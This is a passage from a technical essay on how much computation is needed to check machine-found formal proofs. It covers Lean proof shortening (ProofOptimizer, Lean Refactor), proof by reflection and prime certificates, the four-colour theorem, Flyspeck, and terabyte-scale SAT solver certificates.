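- a(a − b)² ≥ 0
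- b(a − b)² ≥ 0
- a²b + ab² − a³ − b³ > 0, which is the assumption

The left-hand sides must add up to more than 0. But expanding the brackets shows that

a(a − b)² + b(a − b)² + (a²b + ab² − a³ − b³) = 0,

so the assumption was false. The proof term contains the three facts and a proof of this identity. The 11 inequalities that turned out to be useless aren't in it.

Someone who already knows the multipliers can replace the last line of the script:

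```
  linear_combination mul_nonneg ha (sq_nonneg (a - b)) +
    mul_nonneg hb (sq_nonneg (a - b))
```

This version is longer, but Lean doesn't have to search for anything and only confirms the identity. The kernel does about the same work for both scripts.

The search grows quickly with the number of facts, because n facts give n(n + 1)/2 pairwise products. Gu and colleagues found a machine-written proof of a 1983 Olympiad inequality that gave `nlinarith` 18 hints, which alone produce 171 products. A version with six hints, which produce 21 products, cut the checking time from 5.57 seconds to 1.20.

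### Recording what a search found

Several Lean tactics can report which facts they used. Writing `simp?` instead of `simp` makes Lean suggest a `simp only` command that lists the equations the proof needed. If the author puts that command in the script, later checks try only those equations. `grind?` does the same for `grind`. Elaborating the proof then takes less work because the full search doesn't have to be repeated. An exported proof term saves much more work, since checking it requires no elaboration.

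In *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026) automated this kind of rewriting for a competition with 60 existing Lean proofs. An AI agent looked for better versions, and a conventional program then made 16 passes over each result. These passes replaced broad `simp` calls with specific ones, shortened lists of hints for `linarith` and `nlinarith`, and wrote out what `grind?` and similar commands had found.

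The competition score combined proof length, compatibility with different Lean versions, and heartbeats, Lean's measure of work based on memory allocations. According to the agent's instructions, a longer proof can score better if it avoids enough searching. The average score was 82 out of 100. Since every proof worked on every required version, this implies that length and heartbeats together fell by an average of 73%. Nearly all the gain came from the agent. The 16 passes improved 28 proofs but raised the average score by only 0.11 points.

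The agent's search took about 48 hours on four A100 GPUs, or roughly three GPU-hours per proof. At $3 per GPU-hour, each proof cost about $9.50. If the new version saves 10 seconds of core time per check, and a core-hour costs 5 cents, people would have to check it nearly 70,000 times to recover that cost. This could make sense for a library that thousands of people build, but not for a gate that checks each proof once. Replacing `simp` with `simp only` takes much less compute, about one extra run of the tactic.

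### ProofOptimizer

Gu and colleagues trained a model to shorten proofs. They broke solutions to existing problems into separate theorems, discarded the trivial ones, and ran Goedel-Prover-V2 on the remaining 307,000. It proved 145,000 of them, and these proofs became the training data.

The 7-billion-parameter model wrote four shorter versions of each proof, and Lean checked them. If the shortest correct version was at least 20% shorter than the original, Gu and colleagues trained the model on the two proofs as a pair. They repeated this for three rounds and needed no human examples of simplification. They also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the share of the proof removed. This improved results with a single attempt but made the model's outputs less varied, so results with 32 attempts were slightly worse.

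ProofOptimizer first removes tactics that do nothing. The model then suggests shorter versions of the proof, and the system keeps the shortest correct one and repeats this step. The full procedure used six rounds of 64 suggestions and two rounds of 1,024, so Lean had 2,432 candidates to check per proof.

ProofOptimizer reduced the average length of 194 of Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs from 334 tokens to 75, and that of 75 PutnamBench proofs from 1,468 to 811. It also shortened four of Seed-Prover's proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 44% to 54%. One of them had 4,357 lines, and its text was 16 times as long as the corresponding proof in ordinary language.

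Shorter proofs also help in training provers. A model that Gu and colleagues trained on the shortened proofs scored about 2% higher on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

These figures come without a direct comparison to human-written Lean proofs of the same theorems, but later work gives a rough idea of how much more redundancy machine-written proofs contain. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used one system to shorten both kinds of proof. It removed 88% of the length of the machine-written miniF2F proofs and 70% for PutnamBench, but only 20% to 34% for four research projects written mainly by people. Some of the difference may arise because the research proofs depend on many other lemmas in the same project, which makes them harder to rewrite.

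### Whether shorter proofs check faster

Most of ProofOptimizer's shortened proofs ran faster. Of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 had a speedup of more than 10%, and 22 of more than 50%. Of the 194 miniF2F proofs, 114 had a speedup of more than 10%, and 56 of more than 50%. These times include elaboration and kernel checking but not loading Mathlib.

Some proofs became much slower, though. One original proof used a formula to add up 98 terms of a sequence. The shortened version wrote out every term, left the arithmetic to `simp_all` and `linarith`, and took 10.8 seconds instead of 0.9. Gu and colleagues attribute the delay to the large proof terms this produces, so a shorter script can mean more work for the kernel.

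In another case, the original proof tried 71 values of one number and used `omega` to eliminate 69 of them before trying values for a second number. When ProofOptimizer removed the call to `omega`, Lean had to try about 5,000 pairs, and the checking time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

Lu and colleagues re-timed ProofOptimizer's proofs and compared them with proofs from their own system, which gives a general-purpose model rewriting strategies from a database of 9,237, each labelled with the time it typically saves. The system can choose strategies by how well they fit the proof, which favours short results, or prioritise those that save the most time.

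| Benchmark | Method | Reduction in length | Average change in time | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | ProofOptimizer | 87.9% | 13% slower | 0.97 s |
| miniF2F | Lean Refactor, for length | 88.4% | 104% slower | 1.46 s |
| miniF2F | Lean Refactor, for speed | — | 30% less time | 3.14 s |
| PutnamBench | ProofOptimizer | 57.2% | 21% less time | 8.16 s |
| PutnamBench | Lean Refactor, for length | 70.4% | 37% less time | 8.97 s |
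| PutnamBench | Lean Refactor, for speed | — | 43% less time | 10.01 s |
| Putnam 2025 | Lean Refactor, for length | 79.3% | 56% less time | 5.58 s |
| Putnam 2025 | Lean Refactor, for speed | — | 60% less time | 6.05 s |

The first two rows show that the proofs slowed down in average percentage terms but took less time overall. Both can be true when a few fast proofs slow down by a large factor. Suppose nine proofs go from 10 seconds to 5, and a tenth goes from 1 second to 16. The average change is a 105% increase, but the average time falls by 3 seconds. Someone who checks all ten saves time, but a gate with a 12-second limit would start rejecting the tenth proof.

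Minimizing heartbeats instead of length avoids most of this. When Gu and colleagues ran ProofOptimizer this way on miniF2F, no proof needed more heartbeats than before, and 138 proofs sped up by more than 10%, up from 114. The proofs were only a little longer, averaging 96 tokens instead of 75.

The original machine-written proofs in the last PutnamBench row must have taken more than 10 seconds each to check on average, because the new versions saved that much. Adding 1.5 seconds to load Mathlib brings a source check to at least 11.5 seconds, nearly four times the 3 seconds estimated from Mathlib's average file. If h1's proofs took that long to check, its $1.08 search cost would be about 7,000 times the cost of a source check, down from 26,000 times.

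### How well length predicts checking time

Gu and colleagues describe length and heartbeats as "generally correlated". Lu and colleagues find only a weak correlation between length and compilation time, which they attribute to short tactics that trigger a lot of computation. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different measures of work and different sets of proofs. Neither supports replacing a time limit with a limit on script length.

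In larger projects also, removing more lines of proof does not necessarily make the build faster. *Lean Pool* (2026), a paper about an AI-maintained archive of formalised mathematics, reports build times before and after several rounds of cleanup. General proof shortening removed 12,515 lines and made the build 5.4% slower, although the build used less memory. A change to proofs about linear programming removed only 249 lines and made the build 24% faster.

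Elaboration time can also grow faster than proof length. The slides on Lean's website describe a test that proves facts about a program made of n similar commands. With Lean's usual framework for writing tactics, the time grows faster than n. With a new framework called SymM, it grows in proportion to n up to 1,000 commands. In preliminary results, moving to SymM took a program verifier called Velvet from about three times slower than Dafny, an established rival, to faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks. Better tactic software can therefore make long proofs faster to check without changing the theorems.

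For whole libraries, export size predicts the kernel's checking time well. Across the seven exports larger than 300 MB in the Lean Kernel Arena, the correlation between size and the official kernel's time is 0.98. Mathlib, by far the largest, strongly influences that number, but the time per megabyte also stays within a narrow range, from 0.17 to 0.45 seconds. A library contains so many theorems that unusually slow and fast ones largely average out.

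### Slow kernel checks from `grind`

Two of the Arena's performance tests show that single proofs don't have this averaging. Judging by their names, both tests come from proofs that use `grind`.

| Test | Size | Official kernel | Time per megabyte | nano-lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grind-field-kernel-cancel` | 2.3 MB | 25.8 s | 11.2 s | about 2.2 s |
| `grind-ring-5` | 9.9 MB | 2.18 s | 0.22 s | about 0.2 s |
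| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 0.34 s | 63 s |

The first file is less than a quarter of the size of the second but takes the official kernel 12 times as long to check. Per megabyte, it takes 33 times as long as Mathlib. The cause is probably algebra that `grind` left for the kernel, though the Arena gives no explanation. None of this time is elaboration, so a gate that accepted only finished terms would still need it.

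Such cases must be rare. De Moura counted more than 2,800 uses of `grind` in Mathlib by January 2026. If the kernel took 25.8 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 20 hours, but the official kernel checks the whole library in 33.7 minutes.

At 5 cents per core-hour, the slow 25.8-second kernel check costs about 0.04 cents, which hardly matters beside a search that costs a dollar. It matters more for an easy theorem. The 13-second search estimated earlier for a 32-billion-parameter model costs about 1.1 cents. The slow check would take twice as long as that search and reduce the ratio of search cost to checking cost to about 30.

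Using a different checker can remove much of the delay. On the slow test, the development version of the official kernel takes 27% less time than the current release, and nano-lean is about 12 times as fast as the current release. nanoda is only 20% faster, so a gate that ran the official kernel and then nanoda would take about 46 seconds on this small file.

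## Proofs that make the checker compute

Some authors deliberately leave calculation to the kernel because it can replace a proof far too long to write down. `grind` probably also left calculation to the kernel in its slow test.

### How proof by reflection works

In many logics, a proof consists only of deduction steps, even when the statement is plain arithmetic. *A computational approach to Pocklington certificates in type theory*, by Grégoire, Théry and Werner, gives the example of 2 + 2 = 4. The proof starts from 4 = 4 and moves one unit at a time, through 0 + 4 = 4 and 1 + 3 = 4, to 2 + 2 = 4. Such proofs become unreasonably long when the numbers are large.

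In Lean and in Coq, an older proof assistant with a similar logic, two types match if they compute to the same thing. A proof of 4 = 4 is therefore also a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, and the proof term contains no record of the calculation.

Proof by reflection applies this rule to whole programs. Grégoire and colleagues use prime numbers as their example:

1. Write a program, `test`, that tries to divide n by every number from 2 to n − 1. It returns `true` if n is at least 2 and none of them divides it.
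2. Prove a theorem, `test_correct`, which says that n is prime whenever `test n` returns `true`. This takes some work, but only once.
3. For each particular number, apply the theorem and let the checker run the program.

In Lean's notation, the whole proof term for 1,789 is

```
test_correct 1789 (Eq.refl true)
```

The last part, `Eq.refl true`, proves that `true = true`, but the theorem requires a proof that `test 1789 = true`. To confirm that these are the same statement, the kernel has to run `test 1789`, which takes 1,787 divisions.

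The term for a 60-digit prime is only 56 digits longer, but no computer could finish checking it. Testing divisors only up to the square root of n, as `norm_num` does, would help, but every two digits added to n would still multiply the work by ten.

### Three ways to settle whether a number is prime

A factorization is an ideal certificate that a number is composite, because the checker only has to multiply. For example, 101 × 9,901 proves that 1,000,001 is composite. Finding the factors may have taken a long search, but the checker doesn't repeat any of it.

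Showing that a number is prime looks harder, since the claim is that no factor exists. A proof by trial division makes the checker repeat the whole search. Certificates named after Vaughan Pratt and Henry Pocklington avoid this search. Pocklington's method uses some prime factors of n − 1 and a well-chosen number a. If the known factors multiply to more than the square root of n, a few calculations prove that n is prime.

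PrimeCert, a Lean library for such proofs, gives 31 as its first example, with a = 3. Since 31 − 1 = 30, the certificate can use the factors 2 and 3, whose product, 6, is larger than the square root of 31. The checker divides three powers of 3 by 31 and looks at the remainders:

- 3³⁰ leaves 1.
- 3¹⁵, whose exponent is 30/2, leaves 30. Subtracting 1 gives 29, which has no factor in common with 31.
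- 3¹⁰, whose exponent is 30/3, leaves 25. Subtracting 1 gives 24, which has no factor in common with 31 either.

These calculations are enough to prove that 31 is prime. For any prime factor q of 31, there is a smallest positive exponent n for which 3ⁿ leaves remainder 1 on division by q. By the first calculation, n divides 30. It can't divide 15 or 10, because then q would divide 3¹⁵ − 1 or 3¹⁰ − 1, and neither shares a prime factor with 31. So n is a multiple of 6. By Fermat's little theorem, n also divides q − 1, so q is at least 7. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for 31 is less than 6, so 31 is prime.

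Trial division would be quicker for 31, but not for PrimeCert's second example, a 60-digit prime. Its certificate fits on a few lines, which list two large prime factors of n − 1, the numbers that prove those factors prime, and so on down to primes below 32. The certificate relies on a variant of the method that requires the product of the known factors to reach only roughly the cube root of n. Repeated squaring computes large powers quickly, so the checker needs at most a few thousand multiplications and remainders. Trial division up to the square root would take about 5 × 10²⁹ divisions, or 15 trillion years at a billion per second.

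Bhavik Mehta, who maintains PrimeCert, reported in the forum thread *Discussion* (Spitters, 2025) that his method took less than a second for all primes of around 50 digits and could handle specially chosen primes of around 400 digits.

Most of the work goes into finding the certificate, which requires factoring part of n − 1. Every prime has a Pocklington certificate, but finding one for a large prime may be impractical. Certificates based on elliptic curves avoid this factoring. Mathematicians expect every prime to have one that a program can find in polynomial time, though this depends on unproved conjectures.

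Grégoire and colleagues call a proof "autarkic" if the checker does all the computing and "skeptical" if an outside program does the hard part and supplies a certificate. The skeptical approach often uses reflection too, because the checker has to run a verified program on the certificate. For a gate, the important factor is how much of the original work the verified program repeats.

### The four-colour theorem

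The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer calculation that took more than 1,200 hours, evidently on an IBM mainframe, according to the blog post *the four color theorem* (2009). Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that depended on programs they couldn't check by hand.

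The argument supposes that some map needs five colours, takes a smallest such map, and shows that it can't exist. Certain groups of neighbouring regions, called reducible configurations, can't appear in this map, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would then extend to the whole of it. The proof therefore needs a list of reducible configurations and a demonstration that every smallest counterexample would contain at least one.

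In 1995, Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof of the four-color theorem, with 633 configurations. Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, used their list in the formal proof he completed in Coq in 2005. Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that showing a configuration is reducible is straightforward but laborious. The 137 largest configurations require about 20 million cases each.

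Gonthier wrote a program in Coq's own language that decides whether a configuration is reducible, and he proved the program correct. The proof for each configuration then takes two steps, applying the correctness theorem and having Coq run the program to confirm that it returns `true`. Formalising the mathematics behind the program took a few months of part-time work, while formalising the geometry of maps took years.

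Gonthier reports in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that Coq took an hour to check the two-step proof for one of the largest configurations. Checking the complete proof took three days. Most of the other large configurations must have been faster to check, since 137 of them at an hour each would have taken nearly six days.

These three days are much less than Appel and Haken's 1,200 hours, but Appel and Haken's computers were almost 30 years older. The programs that Robertson and his colleagues wrote in C, an ordinary programming language, are a better comparison. They took about three hours, so the formal check took about 24 times as long, even on a computer about ten years newer. One reason was that Coq's language had no arrays, which Gonthier partly made up for with more sophisticated algorithms.

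Much of the delay came from how Coq ran programs. Grégoire and colleagues report that later versions compile a program to simpler code before running it, which made computation about 40 times as fast. If that speedup applied to all of Gonthier's proof, three days would become less than two hours. Gonthier expected future versions to need a few hours.

The list of 633 configurations is a kind of certificate. Appel and Haken had found their own list by trial and error, and Robertson's group searched for a better one. Gonthier's proof didn't repeat either search, but it did have to verify every configuration on the list again, which means checking 20 million cases at a time.

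### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998, using a large amount of computation. The referees couldn't fully certify the proof, and it did not appear in full until 2006. By then, Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the finished formal proof, which has four parts.

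| Part | What the checker does | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | Follows the logical steps | 5 hours from scripts, or 40 minutes from recorded steps |
| Linear programs | Adds up inequalities with stored multipliers | 15 hours for 43,078 programs |
| Classification of graphs | Runs a verified program | A few hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Calculates bounds for functions of up to six variables | About 5,000 processor-hours |

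The first row resembles the difference between a source check and a kernel check in Lean. Replaying recorded steps is 7.5 times as fast as running the scripts, because the scripts also search for proofs.

Each linear program is a system of linear inequalities, and the proof has to show that no numbers satisfy all of them at once. An outside program finds multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction, much as Lean's `linarith` does. The checker only has to add up the inequalities using those multipliers, which takes a little over a second per linear program. Hales and colleagues computed the multipliers once and stored them in files.

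The graphs represent possible counterexamples to the conjecture, and the proof needs a complete list of them. The list has 18,762 entries, but the entries alone don't show that it's complete. A program has to generate every candidate, about two billion graphs counting intermediate ones, and confirm that it finds nothing new. Tobias Nipkow and Gertrud Bauer proved such a program correct in the proof assistant Isabelle and then ran it, a method called proof by reflection.

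The other three parts use HOL Light, whose kernel doesn't permit reflection, so the result of every arithmetic operation has to be proved as a theorem from the logic's basic rules. This is the main reason the nonlinear inequalities took so long.

### Why the inequalities took 5,000 hours

A program can't test an inequality on infinitely many inputs, but it can calculate bounds for a function over a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose the claim is that x − arctan x is less than 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The largest value of x is 1 and the smallest value of arctan x is 0, so the simplest upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1, which is slightly too weak because the claim requires less than 1. If the program splits the range in half, the bound is 0.5 on the first half and about 0.54 on the second. Both are below 1, which proves the claim.

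*Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations* (Solovyev and Hales, 2013) applies the same idea with sharper bounds based on derivatives. An ordinary program searches for a workable way to split the domain and records it as a certificate. HOL Light then proves a bound on each piece.

For simple polynomials this saves a lot of work, but for the difficult Flyspeck inequalities it saves very little. The ratios below are calculated from Solovyev and Hales's timings. The first column includes preparation, such as working out derivatives and choosing how many digits to use.

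| Inequality | Preparation and search | Formal check | Search time divided by checking time | Original C++ program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `heart`, a polynomial in eight variables | 16 s | 1.3 s | 12.5 | — |
| `schwefel`, a polynomial in three variables | 7.2 s | 19 s | 0.37 | — |
| Flyspeck 7067938795 | 44 s | 387 s | 0.11 | 0.07 s |
| Flyspeck 5490182221 | 193 s | 1,533 s | 0.13 | 0.4 s |
| Flyspeck 3318775219 | 1,865 s | 15,226 s | 0.12 | 8 s |

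For the three Flyspeck inequalities, checking the proof took about eight times as long as finding it. The certificate lets the checker skip unsuccessful splits, but the checker still has to bound the function on every piece, using much slower arithmetic.

The original C++ program could verify all 985 inequalities in about 10 hours. Solovyev and Hales estimated that the formal check would be 2,000 to 4,000 times slower and take more than four years on one computer. The final run took 5,000 processor-hours, or about 500 times as long as the C++ program. A compiled version of HOL Light and faster computers may account for some of the improvement over the estimate. A second run at another university gave identical results but took 9,370 processor-hours.

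At 5 cents per processor-hour, the first run would cost $250 today, nearly nine times the cost of building Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It finished in less than a week because the team split the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and ran 32 processes at a time.

Dividing the work also meant trusting more software. HOL Light can't transfer a theorem from one session to another without rebuilding its proof. The team therefore modified it to accept a theorem if a digital fingerprint of the statement, with all its definitions and axioms, matched one saved by another session. Hales and colleagues advise auditors to examine this modification.

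### Computation in Lean

Lean's `decide` tactic applies proof by reflection to many everyday statements. For a statement that a program can settle, such as a claim about every number below 50, Lean's libraries often contain a procedure that answers yes or no and a proof that its answers are right. `decide` finds the procedure and runs it. If the answer is yes, the tactic produces a short proof term that makes the kernel run the procedure again.

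The first run, during elaboration, can take much longer than the second, in the kernel. *What is the elaborator doing in this example* (Hughes, 2023) describes a proof by computation that removing duplicates from a short list of zeros leaves one zero. The kernel checked it instantly, but elaboration took three seconds, and that time roughly tripled with each extra zero. At that rate, ten more zeros would raise it to about two days. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, saw no fundamental reason for the difference, but said that the elaborator is more complex, which makes it harder to store and reuse earlier results. An option for `decide` skips the first run and leaves the computation to the kernel.

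How much the kernel can compute depends largely on how it does arithmetic. Lean defines whole numbers by starting at zero and repeatedly adding one, so a calculation with 60-digit numbers would be impossible if the kernel only followed the definitions. But the kernel has built-in functions for multiplication, remainders and greatest common divisors, which are the operations that a Pocklington certificate needs, so PrimeCert's proofs require only the kernel. Grégoire and colleagues, working in Coq without such built-in functions, represented numbers as lists of binary digits and had to write their own functions for remainders and squares. Lean's built-in code makes it faster, but everyone has to trust that code too.

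`native_decide` instead compiles the procedure to machine code, which runs much faster than the kernel can evaluate it. According to Lean's documentation, if the compiled program returns `true`, Lean adds an axiom stating that it did.

Until early 2026, these proofs used a single general axiom, and the kernel called the compiled code. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that the tactic would run the computation instead and add a separate axiom each time. `bv_decide`, which uses certificates from SAT solvers, changed in the same way.

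As a result, the kernel checks a `native_decide` proof in almost no time, however large the calculation, but it doesn't confirm the calculation. Someone who receives only the proof term has to take the result on trust, and someone who receives the source has to run the compiled program again. A very high cost ratio for such a proof would be misleading, because the kernel skips the calculation.

The extra trust goes well beyond the compiler. Carneiro (2025) pointed out in *ofReduceBool and all that*, a forum thread about the earlier version, that Lean lets users replace a function's code with other code for compiled programs, so anyone who accepts a `native_decide` proof is trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported a fault in native evaluation, outside the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed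 in 2026.

A gate can avoid all of this by rejecting any proof that depends on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem. The sender then has to find a proof that the kernel can check in a reasonable time, which may be impossible for a large calculation. Isabelle's check of the Flyspeck graphs also translated the program into another language and ran it outside the logic, so an equally strict gate would have rejected it.

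### When checking takes as much work as finding

The cost ratio approaches one when no known certificate is much shorter than the computation itself, and the search did little besides that computation. Suppose that running the computation once takes an amount of work W in ordinary software, that the rest of the search takes G, and that the checker runs the same computation k times slower. Without a shorter certificate, the ratio is

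(G + W) / (k × W)

If G is small and k is 1, the ratio is about one, and with a slower checker it falls below one. Without G, the ratio would be 1/24 for the four-colour theorem, if Robertson's programs count as the search, and about 1/500 for the Flyspeck inequalities. Both figures are too low for the whole effort, because mathematicians also had to work out which configurations and inequalities they needed.

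AI provers can produce small values of G because a proof by `decide` is only one word long. One attempt by the 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate costs about 1.1 cents. If the model writes `decide` at once and the kernel then computes for an hour, the check costs 5 cents and the ratio is about 0.2. If the model had first spent $100 on other ideas, the ratio would be about 2,000 for the same proof, which would still take the recipient an hour to check.

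Some kinds of claim are more likely than others to have a short certificate. A claim that something exists usually has one, since the sender can supply the thing itself, such as a factor of a number. A claim that nothing is missing, such as that a list of graphs is complete, often doesn't. An AI system might make many claims of the second kind about its own output, for example that a program has no failing input below some limit or that a schedule is the best possible. Sometimes a general proof replaces the case-by-case check, but finding one may need a new idea.

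Primality also shows that a claim of the second kind can have a short certificate once someone discovers the right theorem. This is why the condition refers to known certificates. Usually nobody can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist, so a proof that takes a lot of computation to check today may later take little, even with the same hardware and checker.

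## SAT solver certificates of terabytes and more

SAT solvers are programs that specialise in showing that no example of something exists, such as an input below some limit that makes a program fail. Their certificates can be longer than any other proofs in mathematics, and researchers have recorded the resources needed to check some of the largest.

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false and decides whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes it true. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, as *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) notes, so a program can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. To verify software, an engineer can write a formula whose satisfying assignments are the inputs on which the software fails. An assignment from the solver is then an input that triggers a bug, and the answer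 "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists.

A SAT solver's answer is easier to check when a solution exists than when none does. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can split the numbers from 1 to n into two groups so that neither group contains numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, found a split that works up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second. No split works up to 7,825, and their proof of that takes up almost 200 terabytes. Without a proof, anyone using the result would have to trust that the solver has no bugs.

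### What a certificate contains

SAT solvers work on lists of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and an assignment has to satisfy every clause on the list. In the usual file format, variables are numbers and a minus sign means "not". Here is a small unsatisfiable formula with two variables, a and b:

```
clause 1:    1  2     a or b
clause 2:    1 -2     a or not b
clause 3:   -1  2     not a or b
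clause 4:   -1 -2     not a or not b
```

A certificate adds new clauses one at a time until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) has long been the standard format. A DRAT certificate for this formula has four lines, each of which ends with a zero:

```
1 0
d 1 2 0
d 1 -2 0
0
```

The first line adds the clause "a". To check it, the checker assumes a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so a has to be true. The lines that start with `d` delete clauses 1 and 2 to save memory. Deleting a clause is always safe, because it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The last line adds the empty clause. Since a is true, clause 3 forces b to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

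DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. This lets a certificate justify the use of symmetry. For example, the two groups in the Pythagorean problem are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues put the number 2,520 in the first group.

A DRAT certificate doesn't record which clauses force the values. In a large formula, as Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, explain, checking one new clause can involve thousands of forced values, and the checker has to search for the clause behind each of them. They designed a format called LRAT that lists these clauses as hints:

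```
5 1 0 1 2 0
5 d 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line gives the new clause the number 5. The clause comes next, up to the first zero, followed by hints to use clause 1, then clause 2. The checker looks only at those clauses, in that order, and doesn't search.

The hints make certificates 2 to 2.5 times as large. Most solvers wrote only DRAT, so a separate program, DRAT-trim, had to do the slow search for hints once and save the results. Nobody has to trust DRAT-trim, because the LRAT checker rejects hints that don't work. A gate could therefore require senders to convert their certificates before submitting them.

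DRAT-trim also removes clauses that the final contradiction doesn't need. In one part of the proof of Keller's conjecture, only about a tenth of the 6.18 billion clauses the solver had added were needed.

### Four large problems

The Pythagorean result was the first of four well-known SAT solver proofs with detailed figures. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) showed that 160 is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers from 1 to n with five colours so that a + b = c never holds for three numbers of the same colour. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019) settled the last open case of a conjecture about tilings by identical cubes. It showed that in seven dimensions, every such tiling has two cubes that share an entire face. *Happy Ending* (2024) proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside.

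The times in the table are in CPU-hours. The Keller times are totals for the three graphs that the proof had to rule out.

| Problem | Certificate | Solving | Conversion | Checking | Solving divided by checking | Solving divided by conversion and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | almost 200 TB (DRAT) | 35,100 | none | 16,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Schur number five | 0.88 PB (DRAT) or 2.18 PB (LRAT), compressed | 123,200 | 180,000 | 137,000 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
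| Keller, dimension seven | 224 GB (DRAT) for one of the three graphs | 202 | 101 | 29 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Empty hexagon | 180 TB (LRAT) | 17,300, including checking | none | no separate figure | at least about 1 | at least about 1 |

For Schur number five, checking the certificate took more computation than solving the problem, even without counting the conversion. At 5 cents per CPU-hour, solving would cost about $6,200 today, and converting and checking the certificate would cost about $15,800. Someone who trusted the solver could confirm the result more cheaply by running it again, but the certificate makes it possible to confirm the result without trusting the solver.

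For the Pythagorean triples problem, the ratio of solving time to checking time depends on whether solving includes deciding how to split the problem into parts. That step took 21,900 of the 35,100 hours, and the checker doesn't have to repeat it. Solving the parts took the other 13,200 hours, less than the 16,000 hours needed to check them.

All these ratios are far smaller than the thousands or millions for proofs by AI systems, because a SAT certificate records much of the search, while an AI prover's final proof omits the failed attempts. The solver tries an assignment, reaches a contradiction, and adds a clause that rules out similar assignments. To show that no assignment works, the certificate must contain enough of these clauses to cover every case, and the checker has to work through the contradiction behind each one. For Schur number five, the solver added 11 trillion clauses.

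The solving times also omit the experiments that made the searches feasible. Heule and colleagues first estimated that the Pythagorean problem would take 300,000 CPU-hours. They then hand-tuned the rules for splitting the problem, which cut the total to about 35,000.

### Cube-and-conquer

Three of the four proofs used a method called cube-and-conquer, and the Keller proof split its problem in a similar way. A cube is a list of assumptions, such as "a is true and b is false". One program chooses cubes that together cover every possible assignment, and an ordinary SAT solver then handles each cube as a separate problem.

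The program chooses a variable to split on by trying both values of each candidate and measuring how much each value simplifies the formula. A good variable simplifies it a lot either way. For the Pythagorean problem, splitting this way produced a million cubes in about 1,000 seconds. The program later split each cube again, which produced billions of smaller cubes and took most of the 21,900 hours. The whole problem took about two days on 800 processor cores.

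Each cube has its own certificate, so the checks can also run in parallel. One more certificate has to show that the cubes together cover every case, which is usually easy. For the 312,418 cubes of the empty hexagon problem, a solver showed this in 12 seconds of CPU time.

Splitting can reduce the total work as well as spread it over more machines. Heule and Manfred Scheucher, who solved the hexagon problem, tested this on an easier version that they estimated would take about 1,000 CPU-hours without splitting. It took 231 CPU-hours with 7,393 cubes and 607 with 312,418. The cubes produced by a standard splitting program would have taken an estimated 10,000. Finding a good split raises the ratio of solving work to checking work, because the checker processes only the split that worked.

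### Checking while solving

Storing and sending a certificate can be harder than checking it. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the 180 terabytes for the empty hexagon would take almost 17 days to send, and the compressed LRAT certificate for Schur number five would take more than six months.

Heule and colleagues compressed the Pythagorean certificate to 14 terabytes, which they still considered too large to share, so they published the cubes instead, in 68 gigabytes. With the cubes, anyone can regenerate the certificate in about 13,000 CPU-hours and check it in another 16,000. Counting both steps as checking, the ratio of solving time to checking time falls to 1.2. However, *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the download link was dead by August 2026.

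Heule and Scheucher did not store the hexagon proof. They used CaDiCaL, a newer solver that can write LRAT directly, without conversion, and sent its output straight to a checker on another processor core, which read each line as it arrived. The checker kept up easily and finished as soon as the solver did. It therefore can't have taken more time than the solver, so the table gives a ratio of at least about 1.

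Szeider repeated the computation in 2026 with a checker inside Lean and timed solving and checking separately. The new certificates came to 174 terabytes. In a sample of 1,400 of the 4,882 batches, checking took about a quarter as long as solving, and he estimates 21% for the full run. He doesn't claim that this run proves the hexagon theorem, because an early version of his tool recorded the results in a way that makes them logically inconsistent when combined.

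A streamed check leaves no certificate for anyone else to check, so a sceptic has to run the solver again. Streaming suits a company that runs both the solver and the gate, but it is of little use to a gate that receives proofs from strangers, unless the sender can stream the certificate to it.

### Verified checkers

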